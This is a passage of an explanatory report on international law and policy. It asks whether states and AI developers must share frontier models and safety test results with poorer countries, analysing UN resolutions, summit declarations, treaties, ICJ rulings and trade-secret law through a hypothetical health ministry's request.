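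Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. This moral argument is wider and does not depend on risk. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London barber-surgeons kept secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. The comparison suits a model that saves patients' lives. But they concede that many standard uses of AI are not yet necessary for human rights, and that the human rights argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. That argument would support the hospitals' request for a proven diagnostic tool better than a request for a general-purpose chatbot.

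If the aim is wider safety, the best recipients are those who can use the help to prevent harm. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, since it can stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. They also note that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. By this reasoning, a rival with many laboratories might have a stronger claim to test results than a poor, friendly country with few computers. This aim would mostly justify sharing findings, evaluation tools and limited access for defenders, and would give little reason to share income.

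Sharing can also induce states to join agreements, as treaty proposals such as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggest. An inducement works best if the giver can withhold it from states that refuse or break their promises, which favours chips and internet access over published weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, chooses advanced chips for this purpose. Inducements would naturally go to states whose refusal would matter, perhaps because they could train powerful models or host data centers for others. The ministry's country may have no such leverage, so a system that relied on inducements could leave it out. For states that do have leverage, help with AI development could bring a trailing state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

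A government can hold all three views at once, but it should say which one a particular agreement is based on. Otherwise it may promise fairness to the poorest countries and then send most of the chips to those with the most bargaining power.

### Misuse and dependence

When more people can use a powerful model, more people can misuse it, for example to attack computers or develop biological weapons. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing the means to build AI could bring in more competitors, who may cut safety testing to release products faster. Rich states have an obvious interest in making this argument, but poorer countries also have reason to take it seriously. They often have fewer resources to deal with an attack or an epidemic, so they could suffer most from careless sharing.

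The usual reply is that AI can be shared in a controlled form. A developer can offer a model over the internet, watch for abuse and block users. A cloud company can check whether customers are using its chips to train something dangerous. Narrow applications, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, pose fewer dangers than a general model. These measures answer much of the objection to the ministry's request, but they do not answer the objection to sharing the weights of a dangerous model.

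Open-weight models lag only a few months behind closed ones, which also limits what secrecy can achieve. But those months may be enough for hospitals to fix a weakness before attackers can exploit it with an open model, so the case for delay is stronger when defenders know of the danger and use the time.

But control by the supplier creates dependence. If hospitals reorganise their work around a foreign model, the developer or its home state can threaten to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawing the service could leave the recipient worse off than before the help began. Even if the service continues, its terms may cause trouble, for instance by requiring a country to use one company's cloud or forbidding it to develop a competing model.

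Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Published weights protect hospitals against suddenly losing a model they already have, but they do not guarantee the next version or the chips to run it. AIthropology Lab's *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* (2026), whose title means "being open is not being shared", likewise argues that infrastructure and skills would remain deeply unequal under Xi Jinping's September 2026 proposal for an open-source AI zone among the BRICS group of emerging economies. The group's summit declaration did not adopt the zone as a joint project.

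Refusing foreign AI would not make the hospitals independent either if they had nothing comparable to use. The ministry could reduce the danger by training its own engineers, keeping an older open model ready and asking for long notice before any withdrawal. These precautions cost money, which is another reason to share more than access.

A supplier that can cut off access to a misused model at once can also cut off hospitals to win a political dispute. Sharing the weights removes that threat, but nobody can then recall or correct them. The ministry has good reason to prefer weights if the model's dangers are modest. It has a better case for supervised access, with firm limits on when the supplier may end it, if the model could help disable hospitals elsewhere.

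## What states have promised on AI, and how far the wording binds them

The health ministry can also cite the home state's own promises. The United States and China have both joined texts about spreading the benefits of AI, and in 2024 each persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt one without a vote. But a promise helps the ministry only if it commits a particular state to do something specific.

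### Seven questions to ask of a promise

Diplomats negotiate these texts word by word, so it is worth putting the same questions to every clause:

1. Who has to act? It may be a named state, a group of states or just "the international community".
2. Which verb did the drafters choose? States that "shall" do something accept more than states that the Assembly "encourages" to do it. States that "take note" of a plan accept nothing.
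3. What do they have to share?
4. How much of it?
5. By when?
6. What qualifications apply, such as "where appropriate"?
7. Who checks whether they did it?

The verb in a promise is often the best clue to whether states meant to bind themselves, but it matters only if the document can be binding. Apart from internal matters such as the UN budget, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so even a resolution that used "shall" throughout would be soft law.

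### The main texts

The United States proposed UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to the United Nations, the Assembly "resolved to bridge" the AI divides between and within countries. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan noted that more than 120 countries had co-sponsored the resolution and praised it for promoting equitable access.

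The Assembly "resolved" to bridge the divide, but it has no AI models to share, and no particular state will have broken a promise if the divide widens. The Assembly also called on states themselves to help developing countries gain equitable access to the benefits of AI, but each state can decide for itself how much help is enough.

Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) reports that China proposed the companion text, resolution 78/311. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), covers only non-military AI. Only the last of its fifteen operative paragraphs sets a deadline, and it applies to the Secretary-General, not to states. The Assembly asks for a report at its eightieth session on the challenges that developing countries face.

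States adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to another Assembly resolution, and it follows a similar pattern. Its most definite AI commitments were to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and both were operating by July 2026. States also asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building, and IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* records that he delivered a report. So states can keep a definite promise that does not bind them, at least when UN staff do most of the work and keeping the promise costs governments little.

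In the Compact, states also commit to connect all schools and hospitals to the internet by 2030. This commitment has a clear goal and deadline, and meeting it would help the rural clinic more than a free account with a frontier developer. But it does not make any particular state or donor responsible for connecting the clinic, and it does not include access to an AI model.

Eighty-seven countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. In the preamble, they agree that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its benefits. They mostly "take note" of particular schemes, including a charter on access to basic AI resources, which the declaration describes as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary and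 non-binding collection of shared testing tools and benchmarks. The Commons could be useful to the ministry's engineers, but no endorser has to contribute to it.

The EU's handling of the text also suggests that it is non-binding. Six days before the endorsement, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) circulated the text to member states under the "NBI procedure", which the EU uses for non-binding instruments.

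The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these five texts. Under Article 25, parties "shall" exchange, "as appropriate", relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes risks that have come to light in research or the private sector. No other provision in the five texts comes as close to a duty to share safety findings.

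The duty in Article 25 is still narrow and does not require anyone to provide a model. Parties owe the information only to one another, though the convention encourages them to include other states. "As appropriate" gives each party considerable discretion, and none has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so no court automatically has jurisdiction. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Britain also signed, and as a party it would have findings worth exchanging because its AI Security Institute tests American models.

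Under Article 10 of the convention, each party undertakes to adopt or maintain measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities". The ministry might argue that this includes inequality between countries. But the measures need only be in line with the party's existing human rights obligations, and the ministry has been unable to find an obligation to share models among them.

| Text | Who must act, and the verb | What they would share | Amount and date | Main qualification | Who checks |
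|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | The Assembly "resolves"; it "calls upon" states | Help towards equitable access | None | Only a recommendation | Nobody checks individual states |
| Resolution 78/311 | The Assembly "encourages" states that can help | Knowledge, technology, training | None | "On mutually agreed terms" | The Secretary-General reports on recipients' problems, not on donors |
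| Global Digital Compact | States "commit" | Internet connections for hospitals; AI capacity-building | 2030 for connections, none for AI | Voluntary funding for AI | A general UN review in 2027 |
| New Delhi declaration | Endorsers "take note" and "recognize" | Basic AI resources, testing tools | None | "Voluntary and non-binding" | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25 | Parties "shall" | Information on significant effects and risks | None | "As appropriate"; national security | A conference of the parties |

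### One clause rewritten as a duty

The ministry would most like to use paragraph 5 of resolution 78/311, because it mentions both knowledge and technology. In it, the Assembly encourages states, mainly developed countries and developing countries able to help, to "increase" their cooperation on capacity-building. This cooperation includes "knowledge sharing activities and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", technical assistance, training courses and seminars.

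If the ministry quoted this paragraph to the US government, the United States could reply that the Assembly addressed every developed country and that another donor should go first. It could also choose the cheapest item on the list. The paragraph sets no baseline for "increase", so a state that held no seminars last year and holds one this year has done what the Assembly encouraged. It also sets no deadline. If the ministry insists on technology, "mutually agreed terms" allows the developer to quote its usual price. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the United States did enough.

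A binding version would have to settle all of this. For the ministry's two requests, it might read:

> (1) Each Party in Annex A shall require developers organised under its law to give it their safety test results, including failures, before they release a model that meets the threshold in Annex B. (2) Within 30 days of the release, that Party shall send the results to every Party that has requested them. It may remove details that would help an attacker or reveal the model's weights, but it shall describe the danger and state what kind of detail it removed. (3) For five years, each Party in Annex A shall give the public hospitals of the Parties in Annex C free use of such a model, up to the yearly amount in Annex D. (4) The secretariat shall publish a yearly report on each Party's performance. Any Party may bring a dispute about this article to the International Court of Justice.

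Annex A names the states that must act, so that they don't wait for each other. Annex D replaces "increase" with a quantity. The exception for attackers and weights resembles the one in the Commission's articles on preventing harm, but it is narrower than a general exception for commercial secrets. The third clause requires the home state to achieve a result, so a developer's refusal to sell access would not excuse the state. It could buy access from a developer or pass a law to obtain it.

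Most of the difficulty is in the annexes. Governments might accept "shall" if they could still decide the quantity, or accept a specified quantity in a non-binding text. The redraft is binding and specifies the quantity, so it would probably lose the support of many of the states that let paragraph 5 pass without a vote. A treaty with only a few parties could still be worthwhile if they included the home states of the main developers.

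### What the Geneva dialogue added

States had a chance to make their promises more definite at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. But their mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, was only to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions.

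António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and called for "locked-in access for developing countries", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This is very close to what the ministry wants, but a Secretary-General cannot commit the UN's members to it. In a UN transcript, a co-chair of one session recalls that Guterres also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

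The diplomats who chaired the dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent divides in computing power, data and skills make investment, cooperation and access to relevant technologies "essential".
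- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to bring everybody together.

Only the point about divides mentions access to technology, and it fails the first of the seven questions because nobody in particular has to provide what is essential. It is also weaker evidence of agreement than a resolution, since it records the co-chairs' observations rather than a text that governments adopted.

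Several participants wanted firmer results. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, asked states to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions called for the dialogue to lay the groundwork for binding standards of public accountability. Aneja and Gupta (2026) conclude in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn the dialogue into enforceable commitments, but they want it to work towards measures such as mandatory disclosures by frontier companies.

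Aneja and Gupta also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always good, because it distracts from who profits and whether the technology works. The ministry should therefore have evidence that a model helps patients in hospitals like its own before asking a foreign government for it.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has so far mandated no session after that.

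### The solidarity expert's report on AI

The independent expert on solidarity is probably the UN official most likely to propose a duty to share frontier AI. In her first report to the General Assembly as independent expert, *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (A/79/170), Bailliet (2024) begins by calling solidarity "a principle of international law and a universal value". She finds that the world does not share AI's benefits and risks equitably, and that a few technology companies hold too much power.

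Her main proposal is "AI international solidarity by design". When planning and building an AI system, governments and companies would involve the people it affects, including those who never use it. Most of the report concerns discrimination, for example by systems that decide on asylum, welfare or loans.

She therefore recommends that states and companies include vulnerable groups in decisions, assess the effects on human rights, pay for independent audits and set up ways to complain and appeal. In discrimination cases, the institution or company would bear the burden of proof. She also asks the UN for a platform where civil society groups could exchange ideas with companies and officials, and for a fund to support language models in all languages.

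Her recommendations include no duty to share safety research or give other countries access to frontier models. Her calls for "full transparency, including on the training of AI" and for regular outside audits come closest to covering safety research. But the audits would check for bias in training, algorithms and decisions, not whether a model could break into hospital networks, and she does not say that foreign governments should receive the results. This is a little surprising, because she quotes Stanford's finding that developers' secrecy hinders efforts to understand the safety of AI systems.

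Of her proposals, the language fund comes closest to providing access. If the hospitals' patients spoke a language that commercial models handle badly, a new model might serve them better than a frontier model trained mostly on English. But she proposes the fund to protect cultural diversity, and does not say how large it should be or who should pay. She also mentions an academic proposal to pay people royalties when an AI system uses their data, which would be a form of benefit-sharing, but does not include it in her recommendations.

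An expert's recommendations bind nobody, so the gap deprives the ministry of a useful argument, but not of a right. It also shows that solidarity in AI can be a demanding programme of inclusion and accountability without requiring any state to hand over a model.

### What China, the United States and Britain offer

China presents itself as the champion of countries without frontier AI. With Zambia, it hosted a UN meeting that sought, among other aims, to help states "equally share the fruits of AI technologies", according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, and China released an action plan covering areas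 including computing, open ecosystems and security.

An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty, so it may well bind its members. But a treaty can create a headquarters and a council without obliging anyone to share an AI model. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, which gives little indication of how much would be shared. A ministry whose government is considering membership should look for a clause that commits China to provide something definite, and ask for one if there is none.

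The United States has moved away from such texts since it proposed resolution 78/265. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The new administration was free to change course because the resolution was a recommendation, whereas it would have inherited the obligations of a treaty.

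In the same speech, Kratsios said that the United States "wants to share the American AI stack", meaning the chips, data centers and software needed for AI. It is doing this through an export programme. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund have started AI programmes to help poorer countries pay, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" is to send technical volunteers to help public services use what their countries import.

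This is mostly an offer to sell, and a sale is not solidarity under any definition scholars have proposed. But the offer may be more useful to the hospitals than resolution 78/311, because named agencies have programmes that the ministry can apply to. The ministry could apply for a loan and for volunteers who know how to install medical software. It would have to repay the loan, and Kratsios promised neither a lower price nor any test results.

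Washington is slightly more open on safety information. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official took this position in June. The ministry should therefore present its request for test results as a way to prevent attacks on hospitals, not as a step towards global standards.

Britain's proposal fits this approach better. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

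- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on risks could become a promise to share test results and incident reports, which is half of what the ministry wants. No guardrail covers access, although negotiators could use the mention of medicine to add one. But the Compact is so far an aim without a treaty text, and most of the seven questions are unanswered. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

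The G20 is also poorly suited to the ministry's effort to secure a right, because most states are not members and its leaders usually issue political declarations. Under the US presidency, it has already produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Britain would have a stronger case if it already required developers to report incidents at home, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

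### When a state's own statement binds it

Besides proposing a compact, Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise of our AI Security Institute" to other countries. If he repeats this at a summit and Britain then turns the ministry away, the ministry may wonder whether the statement alone created an obligation.

A state can legally bind itself by making a public statement. In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand sued. In 1974 the French president and his foreign and defence ministers said publicly several times that the tests would move underground once that summer's series was over. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France. Australia and New Zealand had not accepted them or given anything in return,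 and the Court said they did not need to. A public statement is enough if the state intends to be bound by it, because other states are entitled to rely on it in good faith.

It is doubtful that France had that intention. It had refused to take part in the case, and the ruling let the Court end an awkward dispute without deciding whether the tests were lawful. The Court also kept to the wording of the promise. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case and failed, because the 1974 case had concerned atmospheric tests.

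The International Law Commission set out the conditions in ten guiding principles in 2006, drawing heavily on the Court's judgments. A statement may bind a state if:

- somebody with authority makes it publicly. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority because of their office, and other representatives may have it within their own field;
- it shows a will to be bound, which lawyers judge from its content, the circumstances and other states' reactions;
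- its terms are clear and specific. In case of doubt, lawyers must read the obligation narrowly.

A state cannot withdraw a binding statement arbitrarily, and withdrawal is harder to justify if others have relied on it.

The International Court of Justice looks carefully at the circumstances in which a statement was made before treating it as binding. In 1986 it refused to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to a news agency about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. This reasoning makes it much harder to argue that promises made at AI summits are binding. Governments could write a binding text at these summits, but in New Delhi they chose the words "voluntary and non-binding".

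### Why repetition did not help Bolivia

A state might argue that many weak promises together create a binding one, as Bolivia did against Chile. Bolivia had lost its coastline to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and for decades Chilean presidents, ministers and diplomats said they were willing to discuss a way for Bolivia to regain access to the sea. Bolivia argued that these statements had created a duty to negotiate.

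In October 2018 the Court rejected the claim by twelve votes to three. Chile had said, for example, that it would listen to Bolivian proposals and try to find a solution. The Court read such words as an expression of political willingness, not as acceptance of a legal duty. It also rejected the argument that the statements could create an obligation cumulatively when none of them did so separately.

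Two other parts of the judgment are relevant to promises about AI. Bolivia cited eleven resolutions on its access to the sea from the General Assembly of the Organization of American States. The Court answered that the resolutions did not bind Chile, and that joining the consensus on some of them did not mean Chile had accepted their content as law. The United States and China can make the same argument about resolutions 78/265 and 78/311. Bolivia also claimed that Chile's conduct had given it legitimate expectations, but the Court found no rule of general international law that makes such expectations binding.

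Estoppel can bind a state without proof that the state meant to be bound. It prevents a state from going back on a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment. Bolivia's estoppel argument also failed, because Bolivia could not show such reliance. The ministry might have a stronger case if it had cancelled its own testing programme after Britain offered to do the work, but it would still need to show that the offer was clear.

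### A pledge at a summit

The table shows how these rulings apply to two real statements about AI and one invented pledge. In the invented pledge, Burnham tells a summit: "From January 2028, whenever our institute finds that a model can disable hospital networks, Britain will warn every state that asks, within 30 days."

| Statement | Can the speaker bind the state? | Is it clear and specific? | Does it show a will to be bound? | Likely result |
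|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios: the United States "wants to share" its AI stack | Doubtful, since he is not the president or the foreign minister | No | No, he was promoting exports | Not binding |
| Burnham: Britain is opening up its institute to other countries | Yes | No. He names no country, service or period | Not clearly | Probably not binding |
| The invented pledge on hospital networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he presents it as a commitment and the summit's text does not contradict him | Possibly binding |

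Burnham's actual offer is closer to the Chilean statements than to the French ones, because Britain could honour it by running one workshop for one country. Anyone could tell whether Britain had kept the invented pledge, which makes it more like the French case. That pledge also covers findings that the government holds, so Britain could make it without a company's permission, though its agreements with developers might restrict what it could share.

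Even a binding pledge could be hard to enforce. Unlike the United States and China, Britain has accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, but with exceptions. One excludes disputes with any country that is or has been a member of the Commonwealth, so Kenya and India could not rely on that acceptance to sue Britain.

The ministry's government would do better to ask for the promise in writing. An exchange of letters can be a treaty if both sides intend it to be, but the letters have to match. In 1950 Bolivia wrote to Chile to propose formal negotiations on sovereign access to the Pacific. Chile replied that it was open to talks, but it described their purpose differently and added that it would want compensation. The Court found no agreement in the exchange. If the ministry's letter names 200 hospitals, a model and a starting date, and the reply expresses only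 general support for future cooperation, the ministry has just another statement of goodwill.

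## Why duties between states do not reach private AI developers

Suppose the United States promises in a treaty with another government that foreign public hospitals will have access to American frontier models. The treaty binds the US government but not the developer that owns the model, which has not agreed to anything. The treaty can affect the developer only through the US government, which may fail to act or find that other laws limit what it can order.

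### The developer is not a party

Only states and some international organisations can join treaties. A government normally carries out a treaty by passing a law that binds people and companies at home. US courts will also apply a "self-executing" treaty, which works as domestic law without a further statute, but many treaties are not self-executing.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that it had to review their cases. One of the prisoners, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but ruled that Texas did not have to apply it because Congress had not made it domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August.

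The ministry could likewise win its case in The Hague and have no judgment it could enforce against a company in California, though the United States would still be responsible for the breach.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The ministry might avoid this gap if international law attributed the developer's refusal to the home state, treating it as the state's own act. The main rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on preventing transboundary harm. Private conduct is generally not attributable to a state, but three of the articles contain exceptions that could apply to a company.

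Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and police forces, even when they do business. It covers Britain's AI Security Institute but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Article 5 covers bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while they exercise it. If a railway company has police powers, the state is responsible for arrests by the company's officers but not for its ticket sales. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

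A state's control over a private group is hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups in the former Yugoslavia. A government would not meet either test merely by being a developer's largest customer.

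The table applies these articles to an invented American developer with several government contracts.

| What the developer does | Is it an act of the United States? |
|---|---|
| It sells a model to the defence department, and refuses the ministry a discount | No. The contract gives the government no control over the company's other sales |
| It decides visa applications under powers that a law gives it | Yes, for the visa decisions only (Article 5) |
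| It tests a model under a government contract, and the model breaks into a foreign hospital | Probably not, unless officials directed or controlled the test itself (Article 8) |
| It cuts off foreign hospitals because the government told it to | Yes (Article 8), and the government's instruction is a state act in any case (Article 4) |

The case in the last row is plausible, since the United States issued an order in June 2026 that cut off foreign access to two AI models. But the ministry's original complaint belongs in the first row.

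State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company to Iran without proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Zhipu has state-backed investors, but by the same reasoning its commercial decisions are not automatically attributable to China. A refusal to share benefits might be, if those investors had ordered it on the government's behalf.

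Even if the developer's act were attributed to the state, the ministry would still have to show that the act broke an obligation, and it has found no obligation to share models.

A state can, however, breach its own duty by failing to control private people. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as an act of Iran. It held Iran responsible because Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. This kind of argument suits the ministry better because it requires only a duty to regulate developers, not proof that the government controls them.

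### How far a home state must regulate its companies abroad

Human rights treaties require states to protect people from abuses by companies, a duty that is well established within a state's own territory. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights extended this duty abroad in General Comment 24 of 2017. Under the comment, a state must take steps to prevent and redress infringements of Covenant rights in other countries by companies it can control, especially when the victims have no effective remedy in their local courts.

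The committee relies partly on the Covenant's wording. Its comment notes that the text does not limit obligations to a state's territory, although Article 14, on primary education, does refer to territory. This is a fair point about drafting, but it is weak evidence that governments meant to take responsibility for their companies worldwide.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe states' duties more narrowly. According to their commentary, human rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad. Under the Principles, companies themselves should respect human rights everywhere, but this is soft law and does not bind them. General Comment 24 does not bind companies either, because it is addressed to the states that have joined the Covenant, which the United States has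 not.

Suppose the committee is right and the home state is China, which has joined. China would have to stop its developers from infringing patients' rights, for instance by selling hospital records or supplying a diagnostic program that they know misses tumours. This duty would not cover a developer that supplies nothing, because it has not done anything to the patients.

The comment defines the duty to protect in terms of infringements, and a high price for a useful product is a doubtful example of one. The ministry could point to a more generous passage, in which the committee says that by controlling its companies a state may "contribute to the effective enjoyment" of rights abroad. It could also argue that an excessive price for something essential, such as a medicine, can obstruct the right to health. This reply would have some force if only one company had a model that saved lives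 and there was no close alternative.

A treaty could settle the argument over regulation abroad. States have been negotiating one on business and human rights since 2014, but progress is slow. According to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), 63 states took part in the October 2025 session. ESCR-Net (2026) counted just over 35 at consultations in May 2026, where they discussed the preamble and Article 1. Campaigners complained of unhelpful interventions from Saudi Arabia, Japan, Britain and Russia. Talks resumed in October, and the chair plans a revised draft for 2027.

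Even a strong treaty would probably disappoint the ministry. NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights* describes negotiations about corporate accountability and access to remedies for people harmed by companies. If the United States joined, such a treaty could help patients harmed by a faulty model sue its developer there, but it would not give their hospital a better model.

The UN human rights office has applied similar ideas to AI. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office wants states to regulate developers effectively and require them to look for human rights risks throughout an AI system's life. If developers had to publish what they found, the ministry would learn more about the models it might buy, but it would still have to pay for them.

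### What trade-secret, property and investment law permit

If a home state orders its developers to disclose their tests or supply foreign hospitals, the developers could object that the law protects their trade secrets and property. These protections are real, but they restrict the state less than they appear to, and some do not apply to a home state at all.

The main international rule on trade secrets is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property. Information qualifies for protection if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A frontier model's weights easily qualify, and many unpublished test results probably do. WTO members must let the holder prevent others from obtaining or using the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices",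 for example by breach of confidence.

However, TRIPS requires each member to give this protection to the nationals of other members. It therefore does not stop the United States from making an American company disclose its tests. TRIPS matters more if the ministry's government tries to make the same company disclose them.

Even then, Article 39 leaves room for safety oversight. A regulator that reads test results in confidence is not acting like a dishonest competitor. Article 39(3) allows governments to disclose the test data that companies must submit for approval of new medicines and farm chemicals "where necessary to protect the public". It does not mention AI, but it would be odd if governments could warn people about a dangerous pesticide but not about an AI model that can disable hospital networks.

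Some newer trade agreements are stricter. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as it took effect in 2020, forbids a party to demand another party's software source code as a condition of selling the software. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection if they keep it confidential. Whether "source code" includes a model's weights is unsettled.

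Investment treaties also mainly protect foreigners, typically by requiring a host state to treat foreign investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Tribunals often accept genuine public health measures, and in 2016 one rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging rules. A rule that hospital software must pass a safety review would be easier to defend than an order that a developer give its model weights to a local competitor. The developer's home state would face such claims only from the developer's foreign shareholders, and only if a treaty protected them.

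The more serious limit on a home state is its own constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered a law under which pesticide makers submitted health and safety data to the government. It held that trade secrets in the data could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality when it received them and later disclosed them. But a company that submitted data after the law set out what the government might disclose had no claim to compensation, because it had accepted those terms to sell its product.

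That ruling favours a disclosure law that applies to future models and states its terms in advance, but the government's power to require disclosure still has limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to hand over their ingredient lists by brand and allowed the state to publish them. A law that exposed a developer's training recipe, with nothing in return, could fail in the same way, while one that covered only dangerous failures would be more likely to survive.

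The pesticide law also let a later applicant rely on an earlier company's data if it offered to pay for them, and an arbitrator set the price if the two companies disagreed. A government could similarly require an AI developer to serve certain hospitals and pay it a price set by an independent body. The Constitution would then mostly affect how much the government had to pay.

| Order to an American developer | From the US government | From the ministry's government |
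|---|---|---|
| Give a regulator the safety tests in confidence | Generally possible, with a suitable law | Generally possible, as a condition of approving the model |
| Publish dangerous failures | Possible if the law gives notice and leaves out unnecessary secrets | Defensible as a safety measure |
| Serve public hospitals at a set price | Possible, but compensation may be due | Possible, but the developer can leave the market |
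| Hand over the weights | Very likely to require full compensation | Could breach an investment treaty without compensation, and hard to enforce if the weights are abroad |

An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of certain safety tests to the US government, but foreign hospitals had no right to see them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

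The ministry can do some of this itself by refusing to buy a model, or to approve it for diagnosis, until the developer hands over the relevant tests. CADE's summary of the UN human rights report identifies procurement as a major gap, because governments often buy AI without strong rules on transparency. The ministry doesn't need an international obligation to set these conditions, but it does need enough buying power to keep the developer from leaving the market. Several small countries would have more buying power if they adopted the same conditions.

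### What developers have promised

Developers have also made promises, and some sound more generous than anything states have written. OpenAI commits in its Charter to using any influence it obtains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises to promote the broad adoption of safety research. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it promises to stop competing with that project and help it instead.

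The Charter says OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, and the person owed it can often sue. Humanity cannot sue, and no court is likely to let the ministry sue on its behalf. The Charter also sets no amounts or dates.

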